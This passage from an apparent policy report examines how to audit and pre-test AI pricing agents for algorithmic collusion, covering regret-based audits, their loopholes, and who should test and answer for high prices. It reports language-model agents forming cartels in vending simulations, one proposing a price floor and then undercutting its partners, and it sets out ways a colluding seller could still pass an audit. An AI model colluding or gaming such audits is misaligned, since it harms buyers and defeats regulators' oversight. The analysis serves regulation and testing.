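A seller with low calibrated regret is close to making the best response to the market it faces, and Hartline and colleagues count that as not colluding. Hartline's survey, *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), argues that competitive behaviour is easier to define than collusion, and that any seller should be able to meet the rule against collusion on its own, whatever its rivals do. Known learning algorithms make this possible when the rule requires low calibrated regret.

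If all sellers have low regret, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, in which prices behave as if a mediator drew a set of them and privately told each seller its own, and no seller could gain by ignoring the advice. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) proves that when two identical firms in a market with logit demand both use algorithms that minimise swap regret, their prices end up within two price steps of the competitive price almost all the time. The guarantee does not cover Q-learning programs, because they will give up profit now for profit later.

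A simpler measure, external regret, compares the seller's profit with that of the best single price. It can fail to detect high prices, as an example from Hartline and colleagues shows. Seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 has a cost of 0.10 and can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, earning about 0.178 per buyer. The best single price, about 0.52, would earn 0.177, so external regret does not reveal a problem. But seller 1 would earn about 11% more if it kept the 0.30 and replaced only the 0.66 with 0.52, and calibrated regret detects this missed profit.

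The audit allows sellers' prices to move together because this can happen without collusion. Hotels in a business district, for example, may all charge more during the week because demand is higher. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that a broad class of good learning algorithms can't avoid generating useful information about each other in some games. They conclude that a blanket ban on implicit information exchange would also rule out algorithms that compete, and they suggest legal safe harbours for algorithms that pass a test on deployment data. Their proof relies on a worst-case game, so it is weak evidence of how often such a ban would do harm in ordinary markets.

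### The refined audit and its appetite for data

The original audit requires the agent to use every permitted price with some probability in every round. A seller may have good reasons not to, such as a preference for 2.99 over 3.00. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop this requirement and instead calculate the highest regret compatible with the log. To do this, the auditor assumes that an unused price would have sold as much as the nearest lower price in use or, if there is none, that every customer would have bought.

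This audit can fail an agent that always charges the same price, even if that price is competitive. Suppose an agent charges exactly the competitive price of 1.473 and sells 47 units each round. If 1.925 is also a permitted price, the auditor has to assume that the agent could have sold 47 units at that price too and earned 21 more per round, so the agent fails. Language-model agents often settle on one price, so to pass they would need software that occasionally replaces it with a random one.

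Both versions of the audit have the same formula for the number of rounds that is enough:

rounds = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × highest price / r)² × (1/π + 1)²

Here k is the number of permitted prices, r the target regret, α the accepted chance of error and π the probability of the least-used price. Demand is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the refined version, π covers only the prices that the agent uses. With ten prices up to 1, a target of 0.05 and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives:

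| Probability of the least-used price | Rounds | Time at one price per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.8 billion | 215 years |
| 5% | 293 million | 9 years |
| 10% | 80 million | 2.5 years |

The pass rule includes the margin of error, so even a seller with an estimated regret of zero would fail until it had a quarter of these rounds. Raising the probability of rare prices shortens the wait but worsens the agent's pricing. If all ten prices must have a probability of at least 1%, a tenth of all rounds are random, which could add up to 0.10 to regret, twice the target.

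The numbers are so large partly because the formula assumes little about demand beyond that it doesn't rise with price. If demand is stable and the rival is steady, much less data can be informative. In the first example, if each of the 100 potential customers decides independently, an auditor can estimate the 7.4 gain from undercutting with a standard error of about 0.4 after 1,000 rounds. An auditor who made these assumptions could reach a verdict much sooner, but a seller could dispute them. Hartline and colleagues accept that their audit suits online markets with very frequent transactions, and leave reducing its need for data as an open problem.

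### High prices that pass

The largest loophole is the seller's cost, because a seller that would fail at its true cost can pass if the auditor allows for a higher one. In a simulation for the refined audit, two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 usually ended at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10, but about 0.003 if the auditor allowed for a cost of 0.30. With a regret limit of 0.006, the seller would pass only if the auditor allowed for the higher cost.

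The usual two-firm market shows how precisely an auditor must know firms' costs. The true cost there is 1, but two agents that hold the monopoly price look competitive if the auditor thinks the cost could be 1.53. A steady price of 1.669, the small DeepSeek model's average, looks competitive at a cost of 1.22. GPT-5.4's price of 1.554 looks competitive at a cost of only 1.09, so an auditor who can't rule out a 9% error in the cost would judge that price competitive.

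Hartline and colleagues suggest that the regulator investigate which costs are reasonable in the industry and that software vendors log the cost each seller enters. The logging seems especially useful, because the seller would then have to explain any gap between the logged cost and its accounts.

An agent can also pass because a rival keeps the price up. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* shows that a seller that never reacts can keep prices high even against an algorithm with low swap regret. If that seller draws its prices from the right fixed distribution, neither side can gain by switching to another algorithm. The paper concludes that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to cover high prices that don't depend on threats.

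Hartline and colleagues reply that the audit would catch the seller with the fixed distribution, whose regret stays high. In a later note, *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, Hartline (2026) adds that this isn't collusion, because one of the two sellers is competing. He concedes that a regulator may be unable to tell a manipulator from a naive seller who never optimises, and says that it must regulate both.

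The reply works only if the regulator audits every seller. If the regulator audited only firms with AI agents, a person or a simple script could hold a high price while the agent priced just below it and passed the audit. Auditing every seller would sometimes be stricter than a market test. DeepSeek looked harmless when it replaced other models in Lee's markets, but it would probably fail the audit because it didn't make a profitable price cut in its market with Gemini.

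### Honest sellers that fail

Any agent that optimises badly can fail an audit, whatever it was designed to do. Hartline and colleagues see little harm in this, since good algorithms are readily available and a profit-seeking firm has no reason to use a bad one. Their argument is persuasive for an agent that charges too much because it optimises badly.

The case for a regret target is less persuasive when an agent charges too little. The small DeepSeek model charged 1.318 when asked to minimise the market price. Two such agents would each have a regret of about 0.7, because either could earn more by raising its price to 1.41. To let them pass, the auditor would have to set a looser target or ignore gains from raising prices.

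Missing information can also produce regret. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies sellers who estimate demand from their own prices and sales and ignore their rivals' prices. In three simulated runs with the same learning rule, one ended near the competitive price, one near the collusive price, and one in between. If one seller experiments much more than the others, the others generally have lasting regret, even though nobody is trying to collude. Wu and Zeevi compare each seller with the best response to its rivals' actual prices, which differs from calibrated regret, so their result doesn't show exactly which sellers would fail the audit.

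### Prior tests and later audits compared

| | Market test before launch | Audit of live data |
|---|---|---|
| Harm before detection | None to real customers | Customers pay until there are enough data |
| Competitive price | Known exactly, but only for the simulated market | Not needed, but the seller's cost is |
| Rare events | The tester can create them, but may not think of them | The log includes any that occur, but an average can hide them |
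| Secrecy | The tester must be able to run the agent | The seller reveals prices, probabilities and sales |
| Main cost | Running many simulated markets | Random prices, record-keeping and waiting |

The delay is the audit's main weakness. In the usual market, where a unit costs 1 to make, buyers lose 38.8 per round when both firms charge the monopoly price instead of the competitive one. If the firms set prices every 15 minutes, this adds up to about 1.4 million in a year.

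The audit has the advantage of using data from the real market, with actual rivals and demand, while a market test depends on the accuracy of its simulation. But charging the monopoly price for one week in the year adds only 0.14 to an agent's average regret. To detect this, the auditor would have to examine shorter periods, each with less data.

An audit also covers only one stretch of an agent's history, which may not show everything the algorithm can do. Hartline and colleagues describe a seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one. The seller passes the audit if the coin picks the competitive one. Twenty fresh runs of a market test, each with a new toss, would almost certainly expose the collusive algorithm.

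*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) describes a compromise on secrecy in which the auditor can query frozen agents but cannot see their code. The auditor maps which prices follow from which and looks for features associated with reward and punishment, such as many paths running through one situation. Two of these features correlated strongly with the profit index among Q-learning programs. The map is manageable for a program that remembers one round, but not for a language model with a long price history.

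### Using both

Each method covers what the other misses, so a sensible scheme would start with a market test and keep a log from the first day of deployment. For a language-model agent, the log should also record the model version, the full prompt, the data the agent saw and the cost the seller entered. The software that adds the random prices can record their probabilities.

Long before the log is large enough for a formal audit, the deployer can use it to compare the agent's real margins and its reactions to rivals' price cuts with those in the market test. If they differ, the tester can use the log to correct the simulator. A person or regulator could also intervene in the agent's prices while it runs, but Anto and Vazquez found in *Oversight is Not Compliance* that the effects of live intervention varied by model.

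The following events should lead to a new market test:

- **The agent changes.** This includes a new model version, prompt, memory setting or pricing rule, even if the vendor made the change.
- **Its data change.** *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that when firms update their prices at different times, collusion depends strongly on the information to which the algorithms respond.
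- **The market changes.** A firm enters or leaves, a large rival switches software, or costs or demand move outside the tested range.
- **The log looks worse than the test.** Margins or estimated regret rise well above their earlier levels.

When the agent or its data change, the deployer can keep the old version running until the new one passes. When the market changes, the deployer can't do this because the old version is in doubt. The simpler fallback tool can set prices until the agent's results on a short screening test are close to its original ones.

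## Who should run the tests

As of late 2026, no competition authority in the United Kingdom, the European Union or the United States requires a firm to run a market test before an agent sets its prices. Investment firms in Europe must test their trading algorithms, but retailers have no comparable duty. Routine market tests would need someone to run them, pay for them and answer for any mistakes. The candidates are developers, deployers, competition authorities, independent certifiers and online marketplaces.

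### What competition law asks for now

The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) surveyed the G7 economies as of July 2025. Few had rules that apply before a firm uses a pricing algorithm. Most authorities had published studies or run consultations, and the few cases they had opened mainly concerned familiar offences such as price-fixing and exchanging confidential information. The survey calls tacit collusion by self-learning algorithms a hypothetical risk, partly because no cases show how serious it is.

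**The United Kingdom** has probably come closest to asking for tests. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) lists deterring algorithmic price collusion as one of its priorities. In March 2026, the CMA's *AI and collusion* advised firms that use language models for pricing to consider stress-testing their prompts and adding explicit instructions not to collude. The advice is not binding, and an instruction not to collude can backfire, as it did with the small DeepSeek model.

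In January 2026, the UK government's *Refining our competition regime* proposed stronger powers for the CMA to investigate algorithms. According to the law firm Wiggin, the CMA might be able to make businesses produce simulated outputs or perform specified demonstrations. That would be close to a power to order a market test, but the CMA would use it during an investigation, not before launch. The CMA's *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation* supports the change and notes that it can already require tests under its digital markets powers.

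The proposal's future is unclear. At the end of October, the UK government was still analysing the responses. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright noticed that the official summary of the planned Competition Reform Bill did not mention these powers, but warned against reading too much into the omission.

The European Union's AI Act does not specifically address competition or algorithmic pricing. Its list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance, but not ordinary retail pricing. The Act also provides for sandboxes, where firms develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision. A firm could test a pricing agent in one, but Van Cleynenbreugel (2024) points out in *Pricing Algorithms and Antitrust Enforcement* that an AI system can satisfy the Act and still break competition law.

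**In the United States**, recent settlements mostly restrict the use of data. The Justice Department sued RealPage, a maker of rent-setting software, in 2024 and later added several landlords to the case. One landlord, Cortland, agreed not to train or run pricing models on competitors' sensitive data, and to use outside pricing software only under a court-appointed monitor. Mohan (2026), a lawyer, similarly concludes from two proposed settlements of late 2025 that developers should keep rivals' non-public data out of their models and allow independent reviews, and that users should watch for unexplained price uniformity. But an agent that sees only public prices could meet all the data rules and still price near the monopoly level.

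The Justice Department's 2024 guidance on antitrust compliance programmes tells prosecutors to ask whether a company assesses the risks of its pricing technology, but does not prescribe a market test. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, does not mention testing. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a tool that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It bans using such a tool as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing others to adopt the tool's recommended prices. A vendor's agent that reads rivals' public prices may fit the definition, but using it would break the law only if there were also an agreement or coercion.

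### Developers

A developer can correct an agent before any firm uses it. Unlike a shop that rents the language model behind the agent, the developer can test the model once on behalf of thousands of deployers, look inside it for signs that it detects the test, and retrain it if it prices too high.

Some simulated markets for testing new models already exist. Andon Labs, an AI company that has worked with Anthropic, created a benchmark in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists pricing, ordering stock and negotiating with suppliers among the agent's tasks. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location.

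These simulations have repeatedly produced open price-fixing. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate price collusion in the Arena, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch on a July experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost the agents $1.50. After its competitors agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

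The simulations are useful for finding agents that propose a cartel, but they don't replace a market test. Agents may keep prices high even when they can't communicate. Vending-Bench 2 also ranks models by how much money they make, so a successful cartel would improve a model's score. It averages only five runs per model, and five runs without a cartel would rule out only failure rates above 45%, at 95% confidence.

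A larger problem is that the model's developer doesn't know the deployer's prompt, costs or data feed. In the experiments by Bichler and colleagues, the same model priced at 1.91 or 1.53 depending on the information it received and how it set prices.

A vendor that sells a finished pricing product knows more about these details, but its customers gain from high prices. In the usual two-firm market, moving from the competitive to the monopoly price raises each firm's profit by 51%. If the vendor charges a share of its customers' profits, its income also rises by 51%. A developer's report of a failure is therefore more convincing than a report of a pass, unless someone else can repeat the test.

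### Deployers

The deployer controls the final configuration, including the price limits and the instructions its staff add. It also has the old pricing tool for comparison and the sales records that a tester needs to calibrate the simulator.

The deployer also has a legal reason to be careful. In the UK, a firm that breaks competition law can face a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover, and individuals can face criminal conviction. But these penalties give the deployer little reason to look for tacit collusion, which is profitable and mostly lawful.

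Testing could even weaken the deployer's legal position. The Royal Statistical Society (2026) told the UK government that firms have incentives not to create evidence that regulators need. Its example is a firm that never simulates how its recommendation algorithm treats different users. A retailer that runs 20 simulated markets and finds a Δ of 0.70 has created evidence that it knew about the risk. In European cases about competitors that use the same pricing software, liability can depend on whether they knew, or could reasonably have foreseen, that the software would coordinate their prices.

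A voluntary scheme would favour retailers that choose not to test their agents. The law could make the test compulsory, or it could protect a retailer that tests its agent and acts on a bad result. Protection alone may not be enough, because a retailer would still save money by not testing.

The deployer also can't see which agents its rivals use. It can test against popular commercial models, but it has to guess its rivals' prompts and settings. A small shop may not have anyone who can build a simulator or judge whether one is realistic.

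### Competition authorities

An authority with the right powers could order several competitors to hand over their agents, and could then test those agents together. No other tester could be sure of having the agents that actually compete in the market. The authority also has no financial interest in high prices.

An Italian investigation of Amazon shows why access matters. Italy's competition authority examined the algorithm that chose which seller's offer to feature in a product page's "Buy Box". It had no access to the algorithm's internal systems and data, so it could only feed in controlled inputs and observe the responses. The OECD warns that this approach may miss how the algorithm works overall, or how it will behave after further learning.

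Authorities have been hiring data scientists, and the CMA has a team that can investigate algorithms, but testing every retailer's agent would be a much larger task. It might also take too long, because vendors replace their models every few months. UK authorities can currently keep a market under investigation for up to three years, and the government has proposed a limit of 24 months with a possible six-month extension.

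Most competition authorities have no power to approve a pricing product in advance. They usually act after a suspected violation, and firms are responsible for assessing their own compliance. An approval system would need new legislation, and a slow decision or mistaken refusal could keep a tool that lowers prices off the market.

In the UK, however, the CMA says it may be able to use a market investigation to remedy harm from coordination without showing that firms reached any understanding. A joint test of the firms' agents could help it choose a remedy, such as delaying the agents' access to rivals' prices.

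### Independent certifiers and marketplaces

**An independent certifier** can specialise in testing, keep a private collection of test markets, and compare products from many vendors. It doesn't profit when retailers charge more. But if the vendor chooses and pays the certifier, the certifier has a reason to be lenient to win repeat business.

Vendors could try several certifiers until one passes their product. A public register of all attempts would prevent this. An authority could also assign certifiers at random and repeat some of their tests.

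A marketplace has data on its sellers' prices and sales, so it could build a more realistic simulator than most outsiders could. It could require a test before an agent may change prices on its site, and suspend an agent that later behaves differently than it did in the test.

The marketplace may nevertheless prefer prices above the competitive level. Suppose it takes a fixed percentage of sales in the usual two-firm market. If we ignore any effect of that fee on the sellers' prices, the marketplace would earn the most when both sellers charge about 1.73, which is more than halfway from the competitive price of 1.473 to the monopoly price. It would earn about 6% more than at the competitive price. Competition from other marketplaces could weaken this incentive, but a dominant marketplace faces less competition.

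Some marketplaces offer pricing tools to sellers, so if they ran the tests, they would be testing their own products alongside those of competing vendors. A marketplace could provide data and enforce the result, but someone else should decide whether an agent passes.

### Trials with real customers

A sandbox is an alternative to a simulated market. A firm tries a new product on real customers for a limited time, and an authority monitors the results. Van Cleynenbreugel proposes this for pricing algorithms. The firm would give the authority the relevant technical and economic information, and when the trial ended, the firm would continue, change or abandon its use of the algorithm.

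Van Cleynenbreugel prefers to admit any firm that has already taken steps to comply with competition law and whose algorithm has not yet had an antitrust assessment. He also considers admitting only firms that recently began using pricing algorithms, but this would disadvantage earlier adopters and might leave existing collusion undetected.

To encourage firms to be open, the authority could give participants immunity from fines, or the law could limit private lawsuits during the trial. Participants would also need assurance that the authority won't pursue them excessively afterward if they do everything they can to comply.

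He identifies several practical problems:

- The algorithm needs enough real data to show what it can learn.
- The authority has to decide in advance how to measure anticompetitive behaviour.
- A trial that is too short can miss what the algorithm learns later, while one that is too long could harm competition.
- The authority needs a costly team of technical experts, economists and lawyers.
- Authorities in different countries could reach contradictory conclusions about the same market.

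A sandbox has real demand and real rivals, which a simulator can only approximate. But real buyers overpay if the agent prices too high. A 90-day trial at the monopoly price in the usual two-firm market, with a price change every 15 minutes, would cost them about 335,000. Limits on private lawsuits could leave them without compensation. Admitting only agents that have already passed a simulated market test would be safer.

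Poncibò and Zoboli's *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2023) covers sandboxes and competition law in general, not pricing algorithms. Some sandboxes leave all existing rules in force, while others let the authority waive some. Keeping the rules reduces the risk of favouring participants over firms outside the sandbox, but it removes an important reason to take part. Poncibò and Zoboli therefore found it puzzling that the draft AI Act offered no exemption. The final Act protects participants from fines under the Act if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith.

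Poncibò and Zoboli's closest example to an antitrust sandbox comes from Greece. The Greek competition authority invites firms to propose projects that promote sustainability, which may include agreements between competitors. It can decide not to apply competition law to a project, and it can set conditions and monitor the results. Poncibò and Zoboli question whether the authority has the money and expertise for this work. They also ask whether it is returning to an older system in which firms notified authorities of their agreements. An authority that approved pricing agents one by one would face the same questions, and probably many more applications.

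### Keeping rivals' information separate

In a later article, Poncibò and Zoboli warn that sandboxes might make it easier for competitors to collude. A joint market test with several firms' agents carries a similar risk. The tester would hold each firm's costs, prompts and price limits, and the results would show how each agent responds to its rivals. If a retailer learned that its competitor's agent always follows a price increase, it could raise its price with less fear of losing customers to that competitor.

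The CMA considers information competitively sensitive if it reduces uncertainty in the market and could influence a competitor's strategy. Detailed results from a joint test would almost certainly meet that definition. The CMA is investigating Hilton, IHG, Marriott and CoStar over whether the three hotel chains shared sensitive information through a data tool that CoStar owns. A careless certifier could let competitors share sensitive information through its simulator in the same way.

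The agents could carry information out of the test. A language model might keep notes about a rival's behaviour, and a learning algorithm might adapt to that rival. The test would then train the agents together, and Q-learning programs that trained together kept prices far higher than programs that had not. The tester should use copies of the agents and delete the copies and their notes after the test.

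Even a summary can reveal too much if a firm can repeat the test often enough. A retailer could submit a script that cuts its price in round 10, then use its reported profit to work out how the rival responded. To prevent this, the tester could report only a pass or fail, limit the number of attempts, and vary the opponents without naming them. The authority could receive the full records if it keeps them confidential.

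### Dividing the work for one retailer

Consider an online shop that sells kitchen appliances. It uses a vendor's pricing agent, which runs on another company's language model. The vendor has 500 retail customers. A reasonable division of the work would be:

| Who | What they test or check | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | The model with common pricing prompts, against itself and other models | The public sees a summary; the vendor sees the details |
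| Vendor | The finished product in 299 runs, with randomly drawn prompts, rivals and market conditions | The certifier and authority |
| Certifier | The vendor's product in 59 new runs with secret settings, then each retailer's configuration in 20 runs | The vendor and retailer see the verdict and conditions; the authority sees everything |
| Retailer | Whether its costs, products, price limits and added instructions are correct | The certifier |
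| Authority | A sample of certificates, and joint tests where prices look suspicious | The firms see only their own verdicts |

The vendor pays for its own tests and for the certifier's 59 runs, but the authority chooses the certifier. The retailer pays for its 20 runs, perhaps through its subscription. With two agents and 300 rounds per run, the vendor's and certifier's tests of the product together take 214,800 model calls. The runs for all 500 retailers take another 6 million. If every retailer instead ran the vendor's full test, the total would be about 90 million.

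A 20-run check is weak evidence by itself, but it makes more sense here because the retailer's configuration should already fall within the range the vendor tested. If it doesn't, the retailer needs a larger test.

If the agent fails, the retailer keeps its old tool. The certifier tells the vendor which general conditions caused the failure, such as rising costs or several copies of the agent in one market, but keeps the exact test private.

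The vendor also knows how many competing shops have bought its agent, which the retailer and the certifier don't. Suppose the certifier tested the agent in markets where one of four shops used it, but three of the four appliance shops in a region later buy it. The vendor should tell the certifier, who then repeats the test with three copies.

The vendor should not tell each shop which rivals are its customers. In a joint study, the French and German competition authorities concluded that firms' awareness of a common pricing strategy can determine whether their conduct is lawful. Sharing a customer list, even for safety reasons, could help the shops coordinate.

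### Who answers for high prices after a pass

A certificate should not give anyone immunity. An agent that passes can still fail in the real market, and a good test result doesn't undo a vendor's use of one retailer's confidential data to set another's prices. The CMA says that pricing consultants who help competitors exchange sensitive information can themselves be liable.

The harder case is an agent that uses only public prices, passes its test and then raises prices in the real market. Under existing law, often nobody would be liable. The OECD describes an open debate over the right standard. Under one proposal, liability would depend on whether the firm took reasonable care and could have foreseen the harm. Under another, it would depend on how far the firm authorised the algorithm's conduct.

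Under a standard of reasonable care, a pass would help the retailer's defence if it kept to the certificate's conditions and watched its margins after launch. Responsibility should otherwise follow control over the change that caused the problem:

- If the vendor adds rivals' prices to the data feed without a new test, the vendor should answer for the result.
- If the retailer adds an instruction to avoid price wars, the retailer should answer for it. The vendor should share responsibility if its software accepted untested instructions.
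- If the model company promised a fixed version but changed the model without notice, it should compensate the vendor and retailer for losses and penalties that result.
- If the certifier used the wrong product version or leaked a rival's data, the certifier should be liable for that mistake.

Prices will sometimes rise even when everyone has followed the rules. The authority should then suspend the certificate while the retailer uses its fallback tool, and the certifier should add the new situation to its tests.

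That would stop the harm but not repay the buyers. Lawmakers could require the vendor or the retailer to compensate them even if neither was at fault. The vendor seems the better choice, because it can compare results across many markets and spread the cost among its customers. But the retailers keep most of the extra profit, so the vendor would need a right to recover part of the compensation from them.
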